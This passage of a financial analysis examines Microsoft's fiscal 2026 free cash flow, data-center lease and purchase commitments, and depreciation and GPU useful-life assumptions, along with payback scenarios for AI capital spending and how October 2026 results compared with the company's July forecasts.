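| Cash paid for property and equipment as a share of revenue | 18% | 23% | 35% | 22% | 40% |
| Net income | $88.1 billion | $101.8 billion | $133.7 billion | $27.2 billion | $35.8 billion |

Free cash flow fell 23% to $19.6 billion in the June quarter. Analysts had expected $13.44 billion on average, according to Sophia and colleagues, so the result probably reassured investors despite the decline.

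The longer trend is less reassuring, because annual free cash flow has fallen two years in a row while net income has grown by half. Free cash flow dropped from 84 cents per dollar of net income in fiscal 2024 to 50 cents in fiscal 2026.

Most of that gap arises because depreciation lags behind spending. Microsoft paid $115.9 billion for property and equipment in fiscal 2026 but recorded only $34.3 billion in depreciation expense. The gains on OpenAI and Anthropic also raised net income without bringing in cash.

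Lower tax payments increased cash from operations. Microsoft paid $21.2 billion of income tax in fiscal 2026, down from $28.7 billion, although the tax expense in its income statement rose from $21.8 billion to $32.2 billion. Part of the reason is that US tax rules let companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner than accounting rules do. The tax Microsoft has postponed because of this timing difference rose from $5.7 billion to $17.7 billion over the year. If Microsoft had paid as much tax as in fiscal 2025, its free cash flow would have been about $59.5 billion.

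This tax benefit depends on continued spending. If Microsoft bought less equipment, it would have fewer new deductions and pay more tax. Free cash flow would still improve, because the saving on equipment would be much larger than the extra tax.

### Spending outside free cash flow

Free cash flow also excludes "other" investing activities, which used $19.9 billion in fiscal 2026 after bringing in $2.3 billion the year before. The annual report attributes the change mainly to helping with the purchase of components.

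Microsoft gives few details, but it presumably pays for scarce parts such as memory, passes them to the companies that assemble its servers, and collects the money later. The amount other companies owed Microsoft under these arrangements rose from $8.2 billion to $27.8 billion over the year. Microsoft spends this money to get servers, but it doesn't count as a payment for property and equipment, so it doesn't reduce free cash flow. Including it would lower free cash flow from $67.0 billion to $47.1 billion for the year, and from $19.6 billion to $9.2 billion for the June quarter.

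Unpaid bills have a similar effect. At the end of June, Microsoft owed suppliers $26.7 billion for property and equipment, up from $6.9 billion a year earlier. Paying that down to the earlier level would have reduced free cash flow by about $20 billion.

Subtracting both amounts would be wrong, because what Microsoft owes for finished servers probably includes some parts it has already paid for, and the server makers will owe that money back. About $47 billion is a reasonable, cautious estimate of the year's free cash flow. Both items also shift cash between years, so some of the pressure on cash flow could reverse when component supplies improve.

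### Commitments for later years

Microsoft's annual report lists the payments it had agreed to make as of June 30, 2026.

| Commitment | Due in fiscal 2027 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Leases, including interest | $32.4 billion | $443.5 billion |
| Purchase commitments | $169.0 billion | $194.1 billion |
| Construction | $29.8 billion | $34.6 billion |
| Debt, including interest | $10.7 billion | $71.7 billion |
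| Total | $241.9 billion | $743.8 billion |

The $443.5 billion lease total includes $329.1 billion for leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centers. The remaining $114.4 billion is rent on buildings and equipment Microsoft already has. News reports often give the $329.1 billion by itself, and adding it to the total would count those leases twice.

The $329.1 billion is for leases that will begin between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033 and run for up to 20 years. It was not debt that Microsoft owed in June, and customers could not yet use the data centers. Some of the leases depend on conditions that haven't been met, and BTW Media points out that Microsoft doesn't disclose how many. If the leases lasted 15 years on average, they would cost about $22 billion a year once they had all begun. Microsoft paid about $12 billion on all its leases in fiscal 2026.

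A year earlier, Microsoft had reported $92.7 billion of leases that had not yet begun. The total has since risen by $236 billion. New signings were probably higher than that, because leases leave the total when they begin, and about $29 billion worth began in fiscal 2026. Jonathan Neilson, Microsoft's head of investor relations, told Sophia and colleagues that the total "can be lumpy" and follows the demand Microsoft sees.

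These leases make it harder for Microsoft to protect itself against overbuilding. Hood has said that the company could slow its chip orders if demand fell, but a 20-year lease would be much harder to get out of. The contracts in Microsoft's backlog last only 2.3 years on average, so if demand fell, it would keep paying rent for years after many of them had ended, unless it could renegotiate the leases or sublet the buildings.

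Microsoft has to pay its purchase commitments sooner, with 87% due by June 2027. They are mainly orders for data centers, but also include "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a buyer pays for an agreed amount even if it doesn't use it. Together with construction, they come to $199 billion in fiscal 2027, more than the cash Microsoft's operations produced in fiscal 2026.

Hood nevertheless expects free cash flow to stay positive in fiscal 2027. This is plausible if cash from operations keeps growing quickly. Some of the commitments may also be for running costs, which cash from operations already takes into account, or for components that fall outside free cash flow. But free cash flow could drop from $67 billion to $1 billion and still be positive.

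### Computing power rented from other companies

Microsoft also rents AI computing power from smaller cloud companies such as Nebius and Nscale. This lets it serve customers before it could finish its own data centers. Another company also finances the chips, usually relying on Microsoft's promise to pay for them.

The annual report doesn't show how much of Microsoft's commitments go to these providers. According to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), late deliveries of outside capacity held down capital expenditures for July to September, so that figure must include some of this capacity. Microsoft presumably adds contracts that qualify as finance leases when the equipment becomes available. Until then, they appear only among its commitments. Contracts that count as services or operating leases may never be included in capital expenditures.

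Capital expenditures can therefore rise or fall by several billion dollars in a quarter because of one provider's delivery schedule. They were $31.9 billion in January to March 2026 and $41 billion in the next quarter. Lease start dates can account for part of a change like this.

### How Microsoft pays for it

Microsoft still pays for its data centers mainly with cash from its own operations. In fiscal 2026 that cash covered all its payments for property and equipment and left $67.0 billion in free cash flow. Microsoft then spent $19.9 billion on "other" investing activities, chiefly components, and $48.7 billion on dividends and share buybacks, which together slightly exceeded its free cash flow.

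Microsoft's cash and short-term investments fell from $94.6 billion to $76.8 billion over the year, partly because it moved money into longer-term investments. An agreement with a supplier restricts how Microsoft can use $3.8 billion of the remainder.

The company owes more on leases than it does to bondholders:

| | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | $43.2 billion | $40.3 billion |
| Finance lease liabilities | $46.2 billion | $66.6 billion |
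| Operating lease liabilities | $22.9 billion | $21.9 billion |
| Total | $112.2 billion | $128.8 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments | $94.6 billion | $76.8 billion |
| Total minus cash and short-term investments | $17.6 billion | $52.0 billion |

Microsoft reduced its debt in fiscal 2026 by repaying $3 billion of bonds, but its finance lease liabilities grew by $20.4 billion. What it owed, minus cash and short-term investments, nearly tripled to $52.0 billion. That is still modest for Microsoft, whose operations produce that much cash in less than four months.

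Microsoft began borrowing from bond investors again in October. Hood said on that month's call that the company would seek outside funding when the terms were attractive, to "preserve financial flexibility". The next day, *Microsoft expects to raise $25 billion in US bond sale, source says* (Azhar, 2026) reported that Microsoft was planning its first US investment-grade bond sale in more than nine years. Microsoft set the terms on October 30 and expected to receive the money on November 4, according to *Microsoft Prices $25 Bln Of Senior Unsecured Notes Offering* (dpa-AFX, 2026).

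The bonds are unsecured, meaning Microsoft has not pledged particular assets, such as its data centers, to the lenders. It can use the money for capital expenditures, share buybacks, acquisitions or repaying older debt, 智通财经 reported. Microsoft has to repay $9.25 billion of bonds by June 2027. If it used the new money for that, its total debt would rise by less than $16 billion.

Microsoft's $25 billion bond sale shows that it no longer wants to rely only on its own cash to pay for data centers, other commitments and shareholder payouts at the same time. The sale isn't a sign that Microsoft is short of money. The company has the highest possible credit rating, AAA, and it could have paused share buybacks instead of borrowing, since it spent almost as much on them in fiscal 2026 as it raised from the bonds.

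## Whether the data centers can earn back their cost

Microsoft's data centers will probably earn back their cost if the chips inside them keep bringing in good money for about six years. If the chips do so for only four years, the investment is close to breaking even. Current profits can't show whether the data centers will earn back their cost, because Microsoft hasn't yet recorded most of that cost as an expense.

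### Why profit looks healthy before the bill arrives

Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over several years, so a company that buys more equipment every year reports costs well below its spending.

Microsoft's cash flow statement for fiscal 2026 lists $38.5 billion of "depreciation, amortization, and other", compared with $115.9 billion paid for property and equipment. That is 33 cents of expense for every dollar spent, down from 46 cents a year earlier. Depreciation made up $34.3 billion of the $38.5 billion. Most of the rest was amortization, which spreads the cost of assets such as acquired brands and technology over time.

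Most of the $115.9 billion will become an expense in later years. At the end of June, Microsoft's property and equipment was worth $313.1 billion on its books after depreciation, up from $205.0 billion a year earlier. All of that except land, which doesn't depreciate, will eventually reduce profit. The $313.1 billion is about twice the company's operating income for fiscal 2026.

Microsoft is already recording part of the cost as depreciation, which rose 56% in fiscal 2026, from 7.8% of revenue to 10.3%. The operating margin held up because other expenses grew slowly. Depreciation is rising at Microsoft's competitors too. According to CTech, annual depreciation at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta could exceed $430 billion within five years. CTech compares this with $372 billion, which is probably the four companies' combined profit in 2025. CTech calls that figure "revenues," but that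 can't be right, since Microsoft alone took in $281.7 billion in fiscal 2025.

### Why chip life matters more than building life

Suppose a company spends $100 billion, two thirds on equipment and one third on buildings, which is close to Microsoft's split in the June quarter. The buildings last 25 years, so they add $1.3 billion a year to depreciation. The equipment adds far more, and the amount depends on how long the company expects to use it.

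| Assumed life of equipment | Equipment depreciation a year | Building depreciation a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $11.1 billion | $1.3 billion | $12.4 billion |
| 5 years | $13.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $14.7 billion |
| 4 years | $16.7 billion | $1.3 billion | $18.0 billion |
| 3 years | $22.2 billion | $1.3 billion | $23.6 billion |

In this example, Microsoft's switch from a 15-year to a 25-year life for its buildings would save $0.9 billion a year. Cutting the equipment's life from six years to four would cost $5.6 billion a year, about six times as much.

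Microsoft's capital expenditures for fiscal 2026, including finance leases, were $145.3 billion (Kataria and Kyal, 2026, *Microsoft postQ*). Assuming the same split, that year's spending will add about $18 billion to annual depreciation if the equipment lasts six years, or $34 billion if it lasts three.

Buildings probably accounted for about $11 billion of Microsoft's $34.3 billion of depreciation in fiscal 2026, which leaves around $23 billion for equipment already in use. If Microsoft had depreciated all of that equipment over six years, switching to four would have added nearly $12 billion of expense and reduced operating income by about 7%. Switching to three would have reduced it by about 15%. These are upper estimates, because some of the equipment is already on a shorter schedule. Dubach (2025), in *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*, estimated that going from six years to three would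 cost companies like Alphabet roughly 10% of their net profit.

Microsoft would therefore still be very profitable if the critics were right about chip life, but the error would grow with each year of heavy spending.

### The dispute over how long chips last

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, made the best-known version of the charge in November 2025. He wrote on X that the large cloud companies were understating depreciation by assuming unrealistically long lives for their chips, and called this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era", the Albany Advertiser reported. He argued that Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, replaces its products every two to three years, so buying more of them is no reason for a company to assume they will last longer.

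Companies publish their estimates of how long equipment will last, so "fraud" is a strong word for them. Microsoft's annual report gives the useful life of its servers and network equipment as two to six years. The report doesn't show how much of the equipment is assigned a life near six years, or give a separate figure for AI chips, so outsiders can't tell how optimistic the estimates are.

Microsoft's competitors use similar lives, as Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, found in their annual reports.

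| Company | Assumed life of servers | Latest change | Effect on 2025 net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 years | none stated for fiscal 2026 | none |
| Alphabet | generally 6 years | none stated for 2025 | none |
| Amazon | 6 years, but 5 for some | cut some from 6 to 5 in January 2025 | −$1.0 billion |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | extended most to 5.5 in January 2025 | +$2.6 billion |

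On the same day, Amazon shortened its estimate of how long its servers last and Meta lengthened its estimate. Amazon's change is the more persuasive evidence because it lowered the company's own profit and Amazon attributed it to the faster pace of AI development. It also means that Burry was wrong, at least for 2025, to say that all the large cloud companies had lengthened their estimates. But Amazon shortened the estimate for only some of its servers, and only to five years, well above the two or three that Burry's argument implies.

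Operators of Delta, an American research supercomputer, physically replaced 0.36% of one type of Nvidia chip a year and 0.82% of a newer type. Those rates come from only six replacements, but they would have to be many times higher to make a six-year chip life unrealistic. Some critics claim that chips physically wear out after one to three years of heavy use, but *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) traces that claim to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet employee. The 9% annual failure rate often quoted from a Meta paper counts interruptions to a computing job, most of which a restart fixes.

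The industry has mostly defended its estimates by pointing to old chips that still work. Zeoli reports that Alphabet's head of infrastructure said in October 2025, shortly before Burry's post, that the company's seven- and eight-year-old chips were fully utilized. Nvidia's chief financial officer has made the same point about the A100, a chip from 2020. Azure rented out Nvidia's V100 until September 2025, eight years after its launch. The contracts Hood described in January cover the whole useful life of Microsoft's AI chips, so the company already has customers for the later years.

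The investment analyst Chris Brightman argues that a chip reaches the end of its economic life, even if it still works, when its revenue no longer covers running costs, the cost of capital and a yearly share of the purchase price. Fortune (2026) reported in April that AI hardware lasts much less by that test than the five or six years that companies assume.

Brightman's test is useful for deciding whether to buy a chip, but less so for deciding when to retire one, because by then the company has already spent the purchase price. An owner should keep a chip running as long as its revenue exceeds the cost of electricity, space and upkeep, unless a newer chip could make better use of the same space and power. So a chip can generate cash for eight years without earning a decent return on its purchase price.

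### What older chips still earn

Rental prices are better evidence than failure rates or retirement dates. According to Zeoli, renting an H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100, cost more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. By early 2025 the price was $3.60. One-year contracts fell to a low of $1.70 in October 2025, just before Burry's post, and recovered to $2.35 by March 2026. The price for immediate use was $2.75 in mid-September.

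Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for the A100 in 2020, and in 2026 it rents for between $1.02 and $1.58. Its price has fallen about 18% a year, but it still brings in roughly three times the 40 cents an hour it costs to run. CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips, signed an A100 contract in August 2026 that lasts until 2029. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes the demand partly to limited power supplies and older infrastructure.

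This is strong evidence against a three-year working life, but weaker evidence about the chips Microsoft is buying now. The A100 aged during an extraordinary rise in demand, when customers took almost any chip they could get, and the industry had bought far fewer A100s than it is buying of today's models. The recovery in H100 prices during 2026 also came during a shortage.

Resale prices would be another check, but large owners rarely sell. Cape Fear Advisors' *The Second Contract* (2026) explains that companies seldom move a rack of servers after installing it, and that loan agreements at CoreWeave and two similar companies, IREN and Nscale, forbid them from selling the servers in the ordinary course of business. A used chip's value therefore depends mainly on the rent it earns after its first contract ends. CoreWeave's lenders accept the assumption that its chips last six years and are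 then worth nothing. But Zeoli notes that loans secured on chips usually must be repaid within three to five years, so lenders avoid relying on the chips' later years.

A chip earns the most in its early years. Zeoli gives the example of an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. Running 70% of the time at the market price, it earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. If it earns about $12,000 in each of the next three years, it will have earned $101,000 over six years, half of it in the first two.

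That buyer recovered the purchase price in about a year and a half, but the timing was lucky. If the same $40,000 chip had rented for $2.35 an hour at first, and that rate had then fallen 18% a year as the A100's did, the chip would have taken more than five and a half years to pay for itself and left almost no profit.

In this example, depreciation reduces profit by the same $6,667 every year. That equals 21% of the cash the chip earns in its first year and 56% in its sixth, so new chips look more profitable than old ones. A fast-growing company owns mostly new chips, which raises its overall margin. In Zeoli's model, depreciation equals 31% of the cash from a fleet that grows 50% a year and 40% of the cash from one that has stopped growing. Microsoft's equipment, measured by cost, grew 63% in fiscal 2026, so this effect may be raising its current margins. Those margins could fall when growth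 slows, even if nothing goes wrong with the chips.

The effect is probably smaller at Microsoft than in the model, where every chip earns the current market price. A customer that signs a contract for a chip's whole life may pay a similar amount each year. Depreciating the chip by the same amount each year suits that income well.

### A simple payback test

Dividing one year's revenue by one year's spending is a common shortcut, but the result can support opposite conclusions. Azure's $101.9 billion of revenue in fiscal 2026 was 70% of Microsoft's $145.3 billion of capital expenditures. A pessimist could conclude that Azure doesn't cover its investment, and an optimist that it pays everything back in 17 months.

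Comparing Azure's revenue with Microsoft's spending in the same year doesn't show whether the data centers will earn back their cost. Much of the revenue came from data centers that Microsoft paid for in earlier years, and much of the spending was for capacity that will earn money in later ones. Microsoft also has to pay for electricity and staff out of that revenue. Besides Azure, the spending covers Copilot, Microsoft's own research and the replacement of old servers.

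A better test asks what an additional $100 billion will earn over its life. It needs five assumptions, and this is a reasonable starting case:

- The money goes two thirds to equipment and one third to buildings, as before.
- The new capacity brings in $30 billion of revenue a year.
- Microsoft keeps 65% of that after running costs.
- Six months pass between paying for the capacity and earning money from it.
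- The chips are worth using until six years after Microsoft buys them.

Microsoft would then receive $19.5 billion of cash a year and recover its $100 billion after 5.6 years. By the end of year six it would have collected $107 billion, and it would still have buildings with 19 years of use left, worth about $25 billion in its accounts. The total gain would be $33 billion, a return of about 8% a year before tax. That is more than the 4.5% interest Microsoft pays on its finance leases, but not a lot for a risky investment.

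Azure's revenue for July to September 2026 was $10.8 billion higher than a year earlier, or $43 billion at an annual rate. That is about 30 cents of new annual revenue for each dollar of the $145.3 billion Microsoft spent in the fiscal year to June. This estimate could be too low, because some of the spending went to Copilot, research and data centers that hadn't opened yet. It could also be too high, because some of Azure's growth came from getting more work out of existing chips.

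Contracts between other companies provide a check. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October that a gigawatt of AI data centers costs about $50 billion to build and could bring in $40 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) compared his estimates with what customers have agreed to pay. The last column below divides the revenue by Huang's building cost of $50 million per megawatt.

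| Contract | Length | Revenue per megawatt a year | Revenue a year per dollar of building cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's short contracts | 3 to 6 months | about $40 million | about 80 cents |
| IREN's recent contracts | 3 years | over $20 million | over 40 cents |
| IREN's contract with Nvidia | 5 years | $18.2–18.7 million | 36–37 cents |
| Nscale's average | 5 years | $13.45 million | 27 cents |
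| IREN's contract with Microsoft | 5 years | $9.7 million | 19 cents |

Huang's $40 billion matches only the shortest contracts. Customers pay that much to get computing power immediately during a shortage, and no one has promised to keep paying it for six years. The five-year contracts range from 19 to 37 cents, so 30 cents is a sensible middle figure. The cheapest is Microsoft's contract with IREN. Microsoft can resell that capacity at today's higher prices, while IREN takes the risk that the chips will be worth little after five years.

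Building costs are uncertain too. *The finances of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. At that price, Nscale's average contract would bring in 35 cents for each dollar of cost.

The margin in the starting case has to be the share of revenue left before depreciation. Microsoft's published gross margin already subtracts depreciation, so using it would count the cost of the equipment twice. Intelligent Cloud's gross margin was 58% in fiscal 2026. If two thirds of Microsoft's depreciation belonged to that segment, its margin before depreciation was about 75%. AI computing probably has a lower margin than the segment's server software, so 65% is a cautious guess. A company that rents a whole data center to one customer could keep far more of its revenue, judging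 by Epoch AI's low figures for running costs.

Changing one or two assumptions at a time shows how much depends on each. The last column includes the value left in the buildings.

| Change to the starting case | Time to recover $100 billion | Gain or loss when the chips retire |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.6 years | +$33 billion |
| Revenue of $45 billion a year | 3.9 years | +$86 billion |
| Revenue of $20 billion a year | longer than the chips last | −$3 billion |
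| Margin of 50% | longer than the chips last | +$8 billion |
| Delay of 18 months | longer than the chips last | +$13 billion |
| Chips last 4 years | longer than the chips last | −$4 billion |
| Chips last 3 years | longer than the chips last | −$22 billion |
| Chips last 4 years, revenue of $45 billion | 3.9 years | +$30 billion |
| Revenue falls 10% a year, same running costs | longer than the chips last | −$1 billion |

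With the other assumptions unchanged, the chips need to last a little over four years for Microsoft to break even. If revenue were higher, at $45 billion a year, Microsoft would make a good return on chips that lasted only four years and roughly break even on chips that lasted three.

Delays are more costly than they might seem, because chips lose value as newer ones come out, even while they wait for a building or a power connection. The case with an 18-month delay and the case with a 50% margin both end with a small gain, but they return only about 3% and 2% a year, respectively, less than the interest rate on Microsoft's finance leases. Delays are common now, and late deliveries have already held up some of the capacity Microsoft rents.

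Falling revenue is the most worrying case. A decline of 10% a year would remove the whole gain, and a decline of 18%, like the A100's, would turn it into a loss of $22 billion. Long contracts protect Microsoft as long as they fix the price and the customers can pay, but computing power sold by the hour or by the token has no such protection.

The test leaves out tax and some sales and research costs, which would lower the return. It also leaves out sales of other products that new capacity makes possible, such as databases and Copilot subscriptions, which would raise the return. The result is good enough to reject the extreme claims that the spending can't pay off and that current demand guarantees it will.

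### What happens when AI gets cheaper

The price of AI is falling much faster than the rental price of chips. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests in mathematics, science and games, and found that it falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

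How fast the price falls depends on what researchers measure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Roodman and Bye found that the price of achieving a particular score falls about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, and less than 5-fold a year two years later.

Customers' bills don't necessarily fall 13-fold. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out that Epoch AI's analysis doesn't measure the average price of AI. Many customers use the savings to move to a better model. The most advanced model on Azure became more expensive in September, when GPT-6 Astra arrived at twice the input price of GPT-5.6 Sol.

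The effect of lower prices on revenue depends on how much more customers use AI. Suppose an insurer pays 10 cents for AI to read a claim and has it read a million claims a year, for $100,000. If the price falls 13-fold, to about 0.77 cents, the same work costs $7,700. The insurer might then have AI check every claim several times, along with its emails and phone calls. At 5 million tasks a year, it would pay $38,500, less than half the original amount, despite using AI five times as much. Revenue would return to about $100,000 at 13 million tasks and reach $154,000 at 20 million.

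CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* expects total spending to rise. The article relies on the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. This can happen when demand is very responsive to price, but it isn't guaranteed to happen with AI.

So far, the rental market supports the optimists. Falling 13-fold a year, the price of a given level of AI performance would have dropped about 2,000-fold between the summer of 2023 and the summer of 2026. The rent on an H100 fell by only about two thirds over that time, and it rose during 2026. Customers have found new uses for nearly all the extra work that more efficient models and software let each chip do. To earn back the cost of its data centers, Microsoft needs a good price for an hour of computing, and that price can hold up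 even while the price of each task collapses.

How much falling AI prices hurt Microsoft also depends on what it is selling. A customer renting chips under a long contract owes the same amount even if AI gets cheaper, though an AI developer that has to cut its own prices may find it harder to pay. When Microsoft charges by the token, a price cut immediately lowers its revenue per task. With Copilot subscriptions, the customer pays a fixed monthly price, so Microsoft benefits when cheaper computing reduces the cost of serving each user. Competition could eventually force that price down as well.

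The danger is that supply and efficiency both grow faster than the number of useful tasks. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), and much of that capacity hasn't opened yet. If demand grew more slowly than capacity, rents would fall, especially for older chips that use more electricity for the same work. Those chips would stop earning money well before their six years were over.

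## How July's forecasts compared with the October 2026 results

Microsoft's revenue for July to September 2026 exceeded the range it had forecast in July, and Azure grew at least three percentage points faster than forecast. But capital expenditures were almost $5 billion below the low end of its forecast, and the contract backlog stopped growing.

Microsoft gave the forecasts below on its July call. The results come from its October press release and from *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the October call by the research company AlphaSense.

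| | July forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $89.85–90.95 billion | $92.28 billion |
| Direct costs and operating expenses | $46.4–46.7 billion | $46.4 billion |
| Azure growth, constant currency | about 45% | 48% |
| Microsoft 365 business cloud growth, constant currency, adjusted | about 16% | 19% |
| Microsoft Cloud gross margin | about the same as June's 65% | 66% |
| Capital expenditures | over $50 billion | $45.2 billion |
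| Windows and devices revenue | down by a low-twenties percentage | −22% |
| Search advertising revenue | up by a mid-single-digit percentage | +12% |
| Xbox content and services revenue | down by a mid-single-digit percentage | −2% |

Azure grew 48%, both as reported and in constant currency. The press release gives only the first rate, and Microsoft publishes a separate constant-currency rate only when the two differ.

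Revenue was $1.9 billion above the midpoint of Microsoft's forecast range. Costs were at the bottom of their range, so all of the extra revenue became profit. Operating income was $45.9 billion, about $2.1 billion more than the forecast midpoints implied.

The Windows forecast was accurate, although Hood had warned that the range of possible outcomes was wider than normal. PC makers were using up the stock they had built in the June quarter, and memory and storage costs had raised PC prices. 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, called the 22% fall worse than expected, but it matched Microsoft's forecast.

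### What the new segments make easier and harder to compare

Microsoft changed its segments for the first time in 11 years, and the October results were the first to use the new ones. "Agents and Infra" combines most of the two segments that contained Azure and Microsoft 365. "Devices and Consumer" contains Windows, devices, Xbox, and search and advertising.

On September 2, Microsoft restated its July forecasts to fit its new segments. According to 财联社's *微软十余年来首次大改财报结构* (2026), the restated forecasts were $75.15–75.75 billion for Agents and Infra and $14.7–15.2 billion for Devices and Consumer. The total was unchanged, so the restatement moved $2.5 billion of quarterly revenue into the consumer segment. Most of that is probably LinkedIn's advertising. 杨 reported in *微软财报大变革* that most of LinkedIn's growth would go into the search and advertising category.

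This makes the 12% growth in search and advertising hard to compare with July's forecast, which covered search alone. Microsoft had expected LinkedIn as a whole to grow by a high-single-digit percentage, so including LinkedIn's advertising would probably have raised the forecast, though not to 12%. AlphaSense's summary also describes the result as ahead of expectations. Microsoft therefore beat its forecast, but by less than the table suggests.

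The figures for Microsoft 365 have a similar problem, because that category now includes GitHub. Greater use of GitHub Copilot helped the category beat the forecast, while sales of some ordinary Microsoft 365 packages were weaker than planned. Paid business seats grew 5%, down from 6% in the June quarter.

Microsoft adjusted its Azure growth forecast to 44–45% when it narrowed the definition, so the forecast can fairly be compared with the 48% result. Outsiders can also calculate growth from Azure's dollar revenue if they use the same definition for both years. 杨 put Azure's growth for fiscal 2026 at about 33% by comparing "over $100 billion" with $75 billion. The actual rate was 40% or 41%.

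Azure's profit is now harder to track because its segment, Agents and Infra, also includes office software. Devices and Consumer had an operating margin of 35%, which implies a margin of about 53% for Agents and Infra. Azure supplies 43% of that segment's revenue, so a five-point fall in Azure's margin would lower the segment's margin by only about two points, and a good quarter for office software could offset that completely. Microsoft still publishes a gross margin for Microsoft Cloud, but that also combines Azure with Microsoft 365.

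### Why Azure grew faster than forecast

Azure's revenue was about $0.8 billion higher than 44.5% growth would have produced, which is a little under half of the company's extra $1.9 billion. The rest of Agents and Infra contributed about $0.5 billion, and so did Devices and Consumer.

Microsoft credited Foundry and higher earnings from ordinary processors. Foundry's revenue more than tripled in a year, after more than doubling in the year to June, and its customer count rose from 100,000 to over 120,000 in three months. AlphaSense attributes the growth to engineers getting more work out of the AI chips, Microsoft allocating more capacity to customers, and higher revenue per token.

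Rising revenue per token is the best evidence of strong demand. 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) reported that tokens from high-quality models sold for more than Microsoft had expected. Customers were either paying more for the same models or choosing more expensive ones despite cheaper alternatives.

The extra capacity for customers is weaker evidence. If Microsoft took it from its own products or researchers, it can't keep moving capacity to Azure indefinitely. Efficiency gains can last longer, and they improve the return on chips Microsoft already owns. As in the June quarter, neither source of capacity shows that demand is growing faster.

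OpenAI probably helped too. By dasTECHNO's figure, OpenAI paid Microsoft about $4 billion more than its quarterly average for fiscal 2026, though that includes revenue sharing.

### Why beating its own forecast is weak evidence

Microsoft has good reason to issue forecasts it expects to beat, since a miss usually hurts the share price more than a cautious forecast does. Azure's constant-currency growth beat the forecast by three to four points in the June quarter (43% against 39–40%) and by the same margin in the September quarter. An investor who had added three points to Microsoft's forecast would have learned little from the October result.

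Microsoft also has some control over Azure's results, because it can give Azure more of its chips while customers are waiting. It has much less influence over how many PCs people buy, and its forecast there was almost exactly right.

Beating analysts' forecasts adds little to beating Microsoft's own, because analysts start from the company's forecasts. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) gives analysts' revenue estimate as $90.69 billion, which is within Microsoft's own range. Analysts expected Azure revenue of $32.32 billion, which works out to 44% growth. Microsoft's shares rose about 2.5% to 4% in most reports that evening, compared with 9% in July, perhaps because many investors had already expected Microsoft to beat its own forecast.

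Azure's growth, measured the same way in both quarters, rose from 42% to 48% in one quarter. This growth is stronger evidence than the amount by which Azure beat Microsoft's forecast, because it doesn't depend on what the forecast was.

### Why spending fell short

Most coverage compared Microsoft's $45.2 billion of capital expenditures with analysts' estimates. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*, pointed out that this spending was also below Microsoft's own forecast. The change in the assumed life of buildings can't explain the gap, because the July forecast already included that change.

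Hood explained that other companies had delivered some computing capacity late (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). AlphaSense's summary of the call also mentions the delays. Microsoft now expects to receive that capacity between January and June 2027, the second half of its fiscal year.

The spending forecast for calendar 2026 supports her account. Microsoft spent $118.1 billion in the first nine months and now forecasts about $170 billion for the year, which leaves roughly $52 billion for October to December. July's forecasts of $175 billion for the year and $50 billion for the September quarter left about the same amount. Microsoft therefore lowered its 2026 total by the September shortfall and kept its plan for the December quarter. If it were worried about demand, it would probably have cut that plan too.

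Forecasts of "over" an amount are also imprecise. A year earlier, Microsoft forecast spending of over $30 billion and spent nearly $35 billion, which CIO Dive described as in line with the forecast. The September 2026 result is a clearer miss because it was below the stated minimum.

Even with the delays, spending reduced free cash flow to $18.6 billion, from at least $25 billion a year earlier. Cash from operations rose 29% to $58 billion, but payments for property and equipment more than doubled to $39.4 billion.

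### The backlog and new contracts

The contract backlog was $677 billion at the end of September, compared with $678 billion in June, so new contracts nearly replaced what customers used. Microsoft had expected about 30% of the June total to become revenue within a year, or roughly $50 billion a quarter.

The backlog was still 73% larger than a year earlier, mostly because of OpenAI. Growth in the part due within 12 months slowed from 37% in June to 29% in September. That is close to Microsoft Cloud's current 30% growth, so it no longer suggests that growth will speed up.

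Commercial bookings fell 12%, or 11% in constant currency. AlphaSense and 格隆汇 both report the 12% fall and attribute it mainly to unusually large Azure commitments a year earlier. The previous year's growth supports this explanation. Bookings rose 112% in July to September 2025, so even after the fall they were about 87% higher than in the same quarter of 2024.

But the September 2026 quarter also included a large Azure commitment, without which the backlog would have fallen further. The customer may have been Anthropic. Herrera reported from Anthropic's October prospectus that the company must spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing power between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses that capacity. That is $14.9 billion more than Anthropic agreed to buy in November 2025. If it added that $14.9 billion between July and September, the backlog would have shrunk by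 about $16 billion without the addition.

In July, Hood forecast "healthy growth" in bookings, excluding OpenAI. The 12% fall in bookings includes OpenAI in both years, so it doesn't show whether her forecast was right.

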